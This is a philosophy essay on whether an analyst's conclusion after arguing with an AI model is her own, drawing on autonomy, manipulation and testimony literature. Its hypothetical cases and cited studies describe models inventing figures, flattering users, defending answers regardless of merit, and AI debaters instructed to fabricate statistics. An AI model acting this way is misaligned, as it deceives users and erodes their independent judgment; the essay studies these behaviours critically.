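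Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether his account extends to beliefs, so it has to be adapted somewhat to fit the analyst. It still explains what is wrong in the worn-down version. If she had noticed that evening that the length of the replies was moving her more than their content, she would probably have stopped and gone back to the interviews in the morning. Tiredness also plausibly inhibits self-reflection. Her conclusion therefore fails the condition even if her doubts later disappear. The deferring analyst meets the condition if she is content to rely on the model, as she might be with a doctor.

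The two versions of the condition seem to give different results for the misled analyst. She fails the 1991 version, because she would have resisted the change if she had known that the model had no source for its figure. She may pass the later version, because she would probably react like someone who learns that a timetable contains a misprint. He changes his mind about the train without feeling that his old belief was foreign to him, and she would do the same, with some annoyance at the model. It is also unclear whether she objects to the process, since her complaint is mostly that the number is false. If the invented figure had happened to match the company's records, she could have learned where it came from and still preferred A.

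### Getting round a person's capacities

Alfred Mele's condition, which Weimer quotes from a 1995 book, does not depend on what the person thinks of the process. Under it, a person S is compelled to have an attitude P, and so does not have it autonomously, if S acquired P through a process that "bypasses S's (perhaps relatively modest) capacities for control over his mental life", if "the bypassing issues in S's being practically unable to shed P", and if S did not arrange the compulsion. These capacities include assessing and revising one's own values.

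De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, retell two cases that Mele uses. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately rid himself of his reservations about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values as she sleeps and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck and Sally now have similar values and a similar ability to weigh reasons, yet many people will judge that he is responsible for killing and she is not. Mele can explain this by pointing out that Sally never got to use her own judgment to assess her new values before they took effect.

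Not every bypass removes responsibility. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, describes Mele's case of Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele thinks Carl is still responsible for the snacks he eats, because the urges are no harder to resist than his ordinary ones. Mele's 2019 condition for responsibility therefore excuses a person only after a much larger intervention. Her values, for which she was responsible, must for years have ruled out even wanting to do what she did. Recent bypassing, to which she did not consent, must then have changed those values suddenly and radically, so that nothing left of them gives her the ability to act otherwise.

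Nothing like this happened to the analyst. The model influenced her mainly through text she read and thought about, and she had no deep commitment against brand A for it to overturn. If its compliment made her warmer towards A without her noticing, she was in Carl's position, not Sally's. The misled analyst could also give up her belief as soon as someone showed her the company's records. On Mele's condition, then, all four analysts hold their conclusions autonomously, or at least without being compelled to. This is a sensible result for responsibility, but it does not capture what seemed wrong in the worn-down version. The replies exhausted her capacities for control without bypassing them, and Mele's wording does not cover exhaustion.

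A good origin may not be enough for autonomy either. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction from the inside. She later judges that she should stop but finds she can't. She developed the desire for heroin autonomously but no longer has it autonomously.

In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues apply the same idea to beliefs. They describe Pat, a 70-year-old who has been convinced for half a century that children flourish only if their parents are married. Nobody manipulated him into this view, and it fits his other values. His son's children are flourishing although their parents are unmarried, but Pat cannot reconsider. Niker and colleagues conclude that autonomy also requires being able to revise one's attitudes in response to new evidence.

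This condition concerns whether the analyst can reconsider her decision after the chat. The convinced and misled analysts both meet it, since new evidence could still change their minds. The worn-down analyst may not, if even a bad season for A's new designs wouldn't make her reconsider. A reviewer who cannot reconsider is a poor safeguard, whatever her state of mind when she approved the recommendation.

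### The four cases of Professor Plum

If outside causes can stop a conclusion from being someone's own, the same may be true of every conclusion, because everyone's thinking has causes they did not choose. Derk Pereboom developed this worry into an argument against *compatibilism*, the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if *determinism* is true. Determinism means that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Pereboom's argument concerns a strong kind of responsibility, in which a person deserves blame just because of what she did, whether or not blaming her would do any good.

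In each of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He also meets the conditions that prominent compatibilists have offered as enough for freedom. He acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and is able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. The cases differ only in what lies behind his reasoning:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, as they know it will, and leads him to decide on the murder. He would not have killed White without it.
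2. Neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they created him and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often egoistic way, which leads to the same decision.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing, in a world where determinism is true.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument in steps. Plum is not responsible in Case 1. No difference between one case and the next gives a principled reason why he would be responsible in the later one but not the earlier one. He therefore isn't responsible in Case 4 either, although there he is like anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom explains this by arguing that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision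 in all four cases. On Pereboom's view, it doesn't matter that some of these factors are people. Plum would still lack responsibility if a machine that came into being without a designer had done the neuroscientists' work.

If Pereboom is right, and determinism is true, the convinced analyst deserves no credit for seeing that A was better. She would also have deserved none for choosing B by herself, since causes she did not control would have produced that choice too. The argument therefore gives no special reason to distrust conclusions that come from talking to a model. Anyone who reasons that a conclusion can't be theirs because a model's arguments caused it is relying on a principle that would leave them with no conclusions of their own. The argument also has little effect on whether the analyst is answerable for her decision, because a colleague can ask for her reasons without supposing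 that she deserves blame.

In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Michael McKenna defends compatibilism by taking the argument's cases in reverse, from the ordinary person back to the manipulated one. He distinguishes "soft-line" replies, which look for a relevant difference between the two people, from "hard-line" replies, which resist the claim that the manipulated person lacks responsibility. He thinks compatibilists should usually prefer the hard line, because an opponent can often revise the story to remove the difference.

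McKenna begins with Case 4, where Plum can feel remorse or pride, resents injuries, is grateful for kindness, and grew up into a moral agent as other people do. Whether determinism rules out his responsibility is the point in dispute, so an open-minded person should start out undecided. If neighbouring cases do not differ in any relevant way, as Pereboom insists, she should also be undecided about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1, and he grants that Pereboom gains some support from starting with that case instead.

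Defenders of this reply often add examples from real life. De Marco and Cyr mention new parents and religious converts who report changing radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. We usually still call a convert's faith her own even if the change surprised her. If McKenna is right, an outside origin does not settle whether the analyst's change of mind was hers, even if somebody planned it. But his reply supports only staying undecided, so it cannot establish that the change was hers.

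For the analyst, a soft-line reply seems more useful than either. The neuroscientists' button works whether or not Plum would have approved of what it does. The convinced analyst changed her mind only because she checked the recalculated profit margin and found it correct, and she would have rejected it if her spreadsheet had given a different result. The worn-down analyst received the same argument but would have given in to a wrong margin just as readily, so the feature that distinguishes an argument from the button was missing in her case.

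Buckareff draws a different contrast, arguing that in Case 1 the route from Plum's motives to his decision passes through the intentions of other people who can guarantee the outcome, so the decision isn't an exercise of Plum's intentional agency. He adds that a device programmed to carry out its designer's intentions would have the same effect. A company that instructs a model to promote its products also acts through a device, but a sales pitch doesn't guarantee what the user decides, since the user can disagree or close the window.

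### Manipulation without a manipulator

The neuroscientists and psychologists in these stories have a definite aim, whereas the analyst's model may have had none for her. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that helps show how much this difference matters. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was, but an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values overnight and she kills her neighbour. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so anyone who excuses her must have some other reason.

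The philosopher Xiaofei Liu has questioned whether such cases count against views that require a manipulator. In his example, a machine that nobody designed sends random radio signals that shape Plum's character and thinking. Liu argues that this Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so he is responsible for what he does. De Marco replies that this depends on the details. If the signals suddenly overturned values that had ruled out murder, Mele's condition excuses Plum, and he clearly differs from most people.

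If De Marco is right, an influence can deprive someone of responsibility even if nobody intended it to. Whether the influence is also manipulation is a separate question, and the answer affects what sort of complaint the analyst could have. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. That description fits the chat, but it also fits any successful argument, so a test for manipulation needs a further condition.

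Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) adds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, meaning a faulty mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons to do what he wants. He might exaggerate its advantages, which would give her a false belief, or put her in an emotional state that makes it seem more appropriate than it is, which would give her an unsuitable feeling. If manipulation has to be an *attempt* to produce such a mistake, a system without intentions can't manipulate anyone. If producing the mistake is enough, the model manipulated the misled analyst, but then the misprinted timetable also manipulated the traveller, which nobody would say.

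Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. A system without intentions can plausibly meet this test. If a website keeps whichever design holds visitors longest, it may end up with one that exploits their impatience, even if none of the engineers knows why it works. Training could affect a model in a similar way if people choosing between answers favor those that flatter them or look precise.

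*The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* defends a stricter view, on which manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. A model that has no intentions can't hide them, but it can give a false impression of having them. When GPT-4 used "we" to describe the BCG consultants' work, for example, it suggested a shared aim that may not have existed.

Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulative when the influencer is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the person. A salesman can meet this test without wanting to mislead anyone, if he uses whatever gets a signature and doesn't care whether it is a good reason to buy. The test also comes close to describing models whose replies do not depend reliably on whether the user's objection is sound. But the weather is indifferent to people's reasons too, and it doesn't manipulate them when a grey afternoon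 makes a house look gloomy. The test therefore must also require that the influence have some aim or function. A function without any intention may be enough, since training can shape a system to produce agreement as evolution shaped flowers to attract bees.

Christian Tarsney has proposed judging AI influence by what people would choose under better conditions, which makes it unnecessary to settle what, if anything, the system intends. For the analyst, better conditions might mean accurate figures and a night's sleep. If she would then have chosen B, the chat led her away from that choice. However, it is difficult to decide which conditions count as better. A model could also flatter and exhaust her into a choice she would have made under better conditions, and its influence would still pass this test.

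Researchers who run experiments on AI persuasion usually avoid these problems by supplying the intention themselves. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of work published up to October 2025, defines persuasion as "an intentional attempt" to change someone and includes only studies that used a model to generate text for that purpose. It describes a study by Timm and colleagues in which AI debaters, instructed to make up plausible statistics, were significantly more successful at shifting people's positions than standard human arguments. The false statistics in that experiment were deliberate. Nobody intended the misled analyst to rely on the same kind of number, but the two situations might look identical to the person reading the figure.

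### Escalation in plain sight

The escalation that the BCG researchers described is hard to classify because so much of it is visible to the user. She can read every table and see that the model is defending its answer, and the model responds to her reasoning with considerations she could in principle weigh. The tests give different results for the two analysts who seem most wronged by the escalation.

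| Test | Worn down | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Christman: would she reject the process? | Caught | Caught by the 1991 version, probably not by the later one |
| Mele: did it bypass her capacities? | Not caught | Not caught |
| Noggle: did it induce a mistake? | Caught only if giving in involved a mistake | Caught, if no intention is necessary |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: was it hidden, and did it exploit a weakness? | Caught only if she did not see how it worked | Caught, if trusting a precise figure is a weakness |
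| Klenk: was it indifferent to her reasons? | Caught, if a function can replace an aim | Caught, on the same condition |
| Tarsney: would she choose differently under better conditions? | Caught only if she would choose B after a rest | Caught |

Secrecy is unlikely to be what makes wearing someone down objectionable. The influence can reasonably be called hidden, because a user who sees every reply may still not know that the model would have defended B just as vigorously as A if it had recommended B first. She might then take its vigorous defense of A as a sign that it has good grounds. But a warning on the screen would remove the secrecy and might do little for her tiredness. A shopper can know exactly what a pushy salesman is doing and still buy the vacuum cleaner to make him leave.

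Noggle counts nagging as an ordinary form of manipulation, so he needs to find a mistake in giving in to it. The worn-down analyst may have made one by treating her wish to be finished as evidence about A. She may also have given an early night more weight than she would normally think it deserved. But if she knew she was giving in only to get home, and judged it worth the risk, it is hard to find a mistake of this kind. In that case she unwisely risked her employer's money, and something else must explain why she half believes in A the next day.

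Klenk's test covers open escalation most easily, but it does so by assessing the model's conduct, which was the same in the worn-down and convinced versions. If the model manipulated the analyst who was worn down, it also manipulated the one who was convinced, even though she redid the calculation and asked the company for its records. Similarly, a careless adviser who says whatever comes to mind can happen to give someone a good argument. She can make the conclusion her own by checking it, although she may still complain about how he treated her. A test of manipulation can therefore identify a fault in the influence without showing that the person's judgment isn't her own.

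### Whether manipulation takes autonomy away

The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, and argues that manipulation need not destroy a person's autonomy at all. Much ordinary experience supports this claim, since people always decide with incomplete information and under influences unrelated to the merits of the case. A man may propose after an evening that his friends arranged, with his favourite music and too much wine, and it would be strange to say that he hadn't decided to marry. If false beliefs and irrelevant feelings were enough to end autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous for a whole day. On this view, the misled analyst still made up her own mind, even though she was wrong about a number.

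Philosophers also have no agreed account of autonomy that would refute Buss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, she and Andrea Westlund write that philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but disagree about how these influences prevent people from governing themselves. Without such an explanation, it is risky to apply conclusions about Beth or Sally to somebody who read a misleading table.

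*Evaluating Manipulation (2025)* takes the opposite view. It objects on Kantian grounds that manipulation and lies "deprive people of agency, insult their dignity, and fail to respect personal autonomy", and on welfare grounds that they replace the choices of people who are likely to know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who know less. Much of this is compatible with Buss's claim, because a lie can fail to respect someone's autonomy without destroying it. For example, a woman who sees through a lie at once may be insulted by it while her judgment is unharmed. Only the charge that manipulation deprives people of agency directly contradicts Buss.

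That charge is more convincing when the influence is extensive. Suppose a ship's navigator gives the captain a false position every hour. The captain weighs each report and gives every order herself, but the navigator determines where the ship goes. The misled analyst is not in the captain's position, because she was given only one false figure in an otherwise sound case and had read the accounts and interviews for herself. Her position would be much closer to the captain's if the model had also summarised the accounts, chosen the interviews and told her which objections were worth raising. Buss could still say that the captain makes her own decisions, and the captain would have to explain them at an inquiry. But those decisions do not give her control over the ship's course, and such control is a large part of what people want from making up their own minds.

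## The view that a person must understand the reasons

On a more demanding view than the two above, a conclusion is a person's own only if she understands why it is right. It is not enough that she accepts the reasons or that nobody manipulated her into accepting them. The captain would meet this standard if she could work out the ship's position herself. She might still leave the job to the navigator on most days, but she would not depend on him entirely, because she would notice when his report did not fit the coastline.

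A famous source of the idea is Kant's 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?". Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He blamed people for it when they had the understanding but not the courage to use it. Someone who relies on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor for diet can say, "I need not think, so long as I can pay". Kant objected to using such help in place of thinking, not to the help itself, and he expected the habit to weaken the ability to think.

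Kant did allow some people to act on judgments they had not made. An officer on duty must obey an order even if he thinks it unwise, and a clergyman may teach doctrines he only half accepts, because he presents them as his church's. The analyst's firm, however, employs her to judge. If she hands in the model's recommendation under her own name, she presents a judgment she did not make as her own, which neither the officer nor the clergyman does.

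### What understanding involves

Kant's essay does not explain what using one's own understanding consists of. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a detailed answer for moral questions. Suppose a woman has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200, and then finds that she could get $300 for it online. A friend tells her to keep to the deal because she promised. On Hills's account, she understands why she should keep to it if she judges that she should, judges that the promise is the reason, and can do six things in the right circumstances:

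1. follow someone else's explanation of why she should keep to the deal;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the fact that she promised that she should keep to the deal;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a deal with a stranger or one that the uncle has already broken;
5. give the right explanation when she knows only that she should keep to the deal;
6. give the right explanation when she knows only the right conclusion about a similar case.

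A good memory might let her do much of what is on this list, but not handle the similar cases. Hills compares understanding to know-how. These abilities take practice, and they are as hard to acquire by hearing the right answer from somebody reliable as swimming is to learn from a description.

Hills claims that understanding matters for virtue and for acting rightly for the right reasons. She thinks relying on another person's word about moral questions is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and she does not claim that a conclusion taken on trust belongs to someone else. The view about ownership adds that a conclusion is a person's own judgment only if she understands the reasons for it well enough to reason further from them without help. This is attractive because a person who can do so no longer depends on whoever gave her the reasons.

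### Reasons that arrive with the belief

In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, J. Adam Carter argues that nobody can know something without *epistemic autonomy*, which is self-government in forming beliefs rather than in acting. He starts from the philosopher Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but most philosophers who study knowledge deny that he knows it.

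To test whether Truetemp fails to know only because he has no reason to trust these thoughts, Carter imagines a device that also makes him believe a supporting reason and base his belief on it. Truetemp still does not seem to know the temperature, because the reason got into his head in the same way as the belief. Carter concludes that autonomy is a separate requirement for knowledge. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, says the bold new idea of Carter's book *Autonomous Knowledge* is that being autonomous neither guarantees nor follows from meeting any of the usual conditions on knowledge, such as justification.

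The improved device resembles a chat model in that both deliver a conclusion and the reasons for it. A person can evidently have reasons available without having judged them. But Carter does not attribute Truetemp's failure to a lack of understanding. His basic condition applies Mele's bypassing test to beliefs, and the deferring analyst passes it as easily as she passed Mele's original test. Anyone who thinks she lacks a judgment of her own about brand A needs a stronger condition.

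Carter also shows why choosing a source is different from knowing the information it provides. If a driver chooses to take hallucinogenic drugs and then crashes, most philosophers hold him responsible, although they would excuse him if somebody had forced the drugs on him. But Truetemp does not come to know the temperature just because he paid the surgeon to operate. Similarly, an analyst who chose to rely on a model may have to answer for that choice even if the conclusion she took from it is not her own.

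### Why morals and strategy seem different from facts

Hills observes that nobody minds if someone takes a friend's word that animals can suffer. It seems odder to take her word that eating them is wrong. Sliwa discusses the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. She defers to a friend instead of thinking about them further.

One explanation is that morality requires more than correct behaviour. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one from duty and one from self-interest, and thought that only the first acts with moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is not responding to what makes the action right. Robert Howell's explanation concerns character. A woman who learns from a trusted friend that she should give to the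 needy may know this and still not want to, and the belief may be unconnected to the rest of her moral outlook.

These explanations show that people who defer may lack something, but not that they would gain it by refusing to defer. Hills herself notes that a belief taken on trust can be the first step towards a more connected outlook. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) says that testimony gives knowledge at best, rather than understanding, but questions whether people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice.

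Sliwa thinks the oddity has little to do with morality. Some of the standard examples involve people who do not know moral basics, which is troubling however they go on to learn them. Others involve disputed questions, and reliable sources on disputed questions are hard to find in any subject. Asking for a verdict can also suggest that someone wants to escape responsibility. Hills accepts that these points explain part of the puzzle and leaves open whether they explain all of it.

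Investment strategy has no clear counterpart to moral worth, so the case for understanding must be different there. If a firm acts on a recommendation to invest in clothing brand A, and A loses its chief designer in March, somebody at the firm must be able to tell whether the advice still holds. An analyst who knows only that the model recommended A cannot do this. The firm doesn't need a similar understanding to use a simple fact such as a customer's postcode. This is a good reason for the firm to want an analyst who understands the recommendation, but it mostly concerns the quality of her later decisions rather than whether this one was her own judgment.

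A better argument about ownership is that strategic and moral questions usually require weighing considerations that have no agreed weights. A company's accounts don't show how much steady earnings should count against faster growth. An analyst who takes the repeat-purchase rate from someone else still has to decide that. If she also adopts the model's weighting, she has left to the model the judgment her firm asked her to make.

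### Handing the question to someone better placed

Linda Zagzebski argues that a self-governing person can have good reason to believe something on authority, and that deferring in this way is a form of self-government. Anyone who reflects honestly on her own thinking will find that she trusts it because, as far as she can tell, it tends to reach the truth. She will also find that some people do better than she does on some questions. If she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what such a person believes than by working it out herself, she should let that person's belief replace her own reasons on the matter rather than add to them. A patient who overrules an excellent doctor whenever she has a strong hunch will do worse over the years than one who never does.

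David Enoch makes a similar case for moral questions, based on the risk to other people. Suppose a citizen must decide whether to support a war. He favoured earlier wars when they began, his friend opposed them, and he later decided that his friend had been right. If he follows his own first impression again, he runs a greater risk of wronging others by supporting an unjust war than if he defers to his friend. Enoch accepts that something is lacking when a person does the right thing without understanding why it is right, but he thinks that avoiding serious wrongs to others matters more.

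Hills describes a more everyday case from Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its less obvious forms, and he resists when the women he knows call a man sexist for reasons he can't see. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Hills agrees that people with good reason to distrust their own judgment may defer.

These arguments show that deferring can be right, and they support the idea that a person who defers makes her own judgment about whom to trust. Someone who puts her savings with a fund manager has made a decision and can explain why she picked him. If the fund buys copper, she has no view on copper, and nobody expects her to have one. The deferring analyst is in the same position if she judges that the model knows more about clothing brands than she does. A defender of the understanding view can accept all this and still hold that the analyst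 has made no judgment about A.

The comparison also depends on whether the analyst has grounds to trust the model. Enoch's citizen has watched his friend judge several wars and has seen how they turned out. The analyst knows the model has been useful, but that may only mean it was quick and wrote clear memos. Investments take years to succeed or fail, so she may never have compared its earlier advice with the results. She could learn little from even an excellent record with spreadsheets about how it interprets store managers' worries. An update can also change the model without changing its name.

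The model's persistence is also poor evidence that its advice is sound. When a good human adviser keeps his view through three objections, that suggests he has considered them and found them weak. But the BCG exercise and the climate tests suggest that a model may keep or change its position for reasons unrelated to the merits. The analyst could get better evidence by testing the model on old cases whose outcomes she knows. Without something like that, the decision to trust it may be entirely hers, but she may have very little evidence to support it.

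### Three studies of moral advice

Zagzebski and Enoch describe how a person could defer well. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used three online studies in the United Kingdom to investigate what people actually do. They reasoned that if people trust the source, the same advice should influence them more when it comes from a better adviser. Advice with good reasons should influence them more than a bare recommendation if they are persuaded by the reasons.

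In the first study, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the uncle and the laptop. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, favoring either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The stated source made no significant difference, even though participants rated the human adviser as more reliable.

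In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after seeing its recommendation. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. It told one participant, who had asked about lazy teammates, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at −33 on average and the sensible one at 38. Yet the quality of the chatbot's earlier answers had no significant effect on how far its final advice moved them. The researchers' estimates imply that selfish advice shifted answers by about 18 points in both groups.

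This could mean that people were judging the arguments on their merits, since an argument can be sound even if its source is foolish. The third study tested this with 663 people, all of whom had used the sensible version and then received selfish advice. One group read the original reasons, another read a plain recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. The absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points towards generosity. The plain recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and the original reasons did not move them significantly further.

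Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred, but only one answer at a time, accepting a recommendation if it seemed good enough and contained nothing obviously wrong. They note that Krügel and colleagues independently found something similar, that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma did not make the advice more persuasive.

The third study is weaker evidence of deference than this suggests. Judging by the averages, the good reasons seem to have moved people about 10 points, and the plain recommendation about 7. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers, which is more than 8 points here, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 3. The restated dilemma also mentioned that the laptop would fetch $300 online, which is the main selfish reason, and some participants may have found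 that reason better on a second look. Because each person got a single recommendation and no chance to argue with it, the result may not apply to somebody who objects three times.

The second study poses a clearer problem for the defence of deference. Participants who had just rated an adviser as terrible followed its next piece of advice about as readily as those who had rated theirs highly. If they were deferring, they were not acting on the considered judgment about whom to trust that Zagzebski's argument requires.

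### Advisers who agree for the wrong reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that separates conclusions from reasons in another way. In it, 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers then built three AI advisers for each of them. Suppose a man cares more about looking after his friends than about achievement, and must choose between going to his friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser tells him to go to the party because being there shows that he cares. Another also tells him to go, but because it will strengthen his reputation. The third tells him to stay at home, arguing that caring for Maya also means not overextending himself.

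After each of eight dilemmas, participants chose which of three advisers they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that gave their reasons but the opposite recommendation 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent. The preference did not last when they considered the same advisers for new tasks. The share of choices that rejected all three advisers also rose, from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

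Park and colleagues' result fits better with a wish to hear the other side in terms one already accepts than with the idea that people care more about reasons than about verdicts. When two advisers recommended the same option, participants showed no clear preference for the one who shared their reasons. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire without asking what they would do, and they measured which adviser people chose, not whether anyone changed their mind.

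That wish is sensible, but it carries a risk for anyone who wants her conclusions to be her own, because she can easily mistake an argument built from her values for something she was about to think anyway. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, warns that people may adopt a model's phrasing too early as the true expression of their own thought. Hills's requirement that a person can explain the matter in her own words offers some protection, provided she tries it without looking at the chat.

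### The convinced analyst and the deferring one

If Hills's list can be extended from moral questions to clothing brands, the convinced analyst meets it about as well as anyone could. She knows what new fact would make her favor B again, so she can handle cases slightly different from this one.

The deferring analyst can follow the model's explanation and repeat it. But if the firm asked her next week to compare two shoe companies with the same pattern of sales and margins, she would have to ask the model again. On this view, the recommendation is not her own judgment, even if it is good.

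Many real users would fall somewhere between the two. Landes and colleagues call deference partial when trust in the speaker is one of several reasons for a belief, as when someone decides against buying an expensive mountain bike partly because a friend gives good arguments and partly because he trusts her. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, propose that autonomy comes in degrees, and they count both figuring things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason among its typical features. On this account, an analyst who understood the margin but trusted the model about the supply contract would reach a conclusion that was partly her own.

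The case of the misled analyst shows that the view needs adjusting. Hills holds that understanding, like knowledge, requires truth, so nobody can understand why A is better by relying on a false figure. The view would then imply that an honest mistake is never the person's own judgment. To avoid this, it should require only that a person can explain and extend the reasons as she sees them. The misled analyst's judgment is then as much her own as the convinced analyst's is.

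A harder problem for this view is that some people judge well but can't fully explain their judgments. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A buyer with thirty years in the clothing trade might sense that A's new designs will fail but be unable to put her reasons into words. A fluent beginner who had learned the model's case could do better than her on every test of explanation. It would be perverse to call the beginner's judgment more her own than the buyer's is, so the view does better if it gives more weight to reaching sound conclusions in new cases than to explaining them.

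### How much of anyone's thinking would be left

The obvious objection to the understanding view is that it implies most of what anyone believes is not their own judgment. Few people, for example, can explain how physicists established that matter has more than four phases. Some philosophers nevertheless took a strict position. *Introduction*, an overview of puzzles about epistemic autonomy, reports that Descartes told inquirers not to rely on other people's ideas, and that Locke denied that the opinions of others give us knowledge even when they are true.

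Recent philosophers have mostly taken the opposite view. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy argues that thinking well means thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. In their October 2026 book, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy argue that the only epistemic autonomy worth valuing depends on other people, tools and technology. This may also be true of moral beliefs. Jones (not the Jones who described Peter) argues that we should take seriously the idea that all justification for moral belief ultimately comes from testimony.

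A defender of the view can reply that not every belief is a judgment. A man believes that he was born on 4 May because his parents told him, and nobody would call this his judgment or fault him for lacking one. If the view covers only questions that a person has set out to decide, it excludes nearly all the facts that people accept on someone else's word.

But people also rely on others for facts when they make decisions. The convinced analyst relied on the company's records, and so on its bookkeepers and auditors. If she had to understand everything down to the till receipts, no recommendation would ever be hers. The requirement must be that she understands how the facts bear on the conclusion, while taking many of the facts on trust.

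Even this cannot be absolute. A judge may need a statistician to tell her how much a partial DNA match is worth, which is a question about how a fact bears on guilt. She cannot reproduce his calculation, but she can weigh its result against an alibi and a witness's testimony, and the verdict still seems to be hers. At most, the view can plausibly claim that a conclusion becomes less a person's own judgment as she relies on somebody else for more of the weighing, from one step in the judge's case to all of it in the deferring analyst's.

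## The view that it depends on the balance of power between person and machine

When an employee changes her mind after a long talk with her boss, her colleagues may doubt that she really agrees, even if he gave good reasons and she can repeat them. He can keep the meeting going as long as he likes, and he knows more about the company than she does. These doubts suggest a fourth view, that whether a conclusion is someone's own depends partly on how much power she has compared with whoever argued for it. A language model isn't the analyst's boss, but it never tires, can answer any objection within seconds, and isn't affected if brand A fails.

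### Gorgias's defence of Helen

The Greek orator Gorgias gave an early and extreme version of this idea in his *Encomium of Helen*, written in the fifth century BC. In legend, Helen left her husband, the king of Sparta, for Troy with Paris, which started the Trojan War. Gorgias defends her by considering four possible causes of her leaving: the gods, physical force, speech and love. He argues that if a man carried her off by force, he did wrong and she deserves pity, and that the same is true if he talked her into going.

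Gorgias starts from the power of speech over feeling. People who listen to poetry shudder and weep at the misfortunes of strangers, and he compares the effect of words on the soul to that of drugs on the body. Knowledge would protect a hearer, but people remember little of the past and cannot foresee the future, so on most subjects they rely on opinion, which is "slippery and insecure". A skilled speaker can replace one opinion with another, as astronomers, courtroom speakers and philosophers do. He concludes that the persuader is like someone who uses force, and that people are wrong to blame the person who was persuaded.

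We do not know exactly how far he took the comparison, because the Greek text is badly damaged at the crucial point. In a translation published in 1972, persuasion has the form of necessity but lacks "the same power". Echeñique (2012), in *El Encomio de Helena y la responsabilidad moral*, reads the passage as giving persuasion the same power as necessity. The defence of Helen works only if something close to Echeñique's reading is right, because a superficial likeness to force would not excuse her.

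Echeñique also shows that the argument overreaches, because it would leave hardly anyone responsible for anything. He thinks that Gorgias's excuses all rest on the idea that force excuses a person because the cause of her act lies outside her. Persuasion works by stirring emotions, and emotions come from the way outside things strike us. A soldier who takes fright at a line of spears and runs is then also acting from an outside cause, so the argument would excuse him too.

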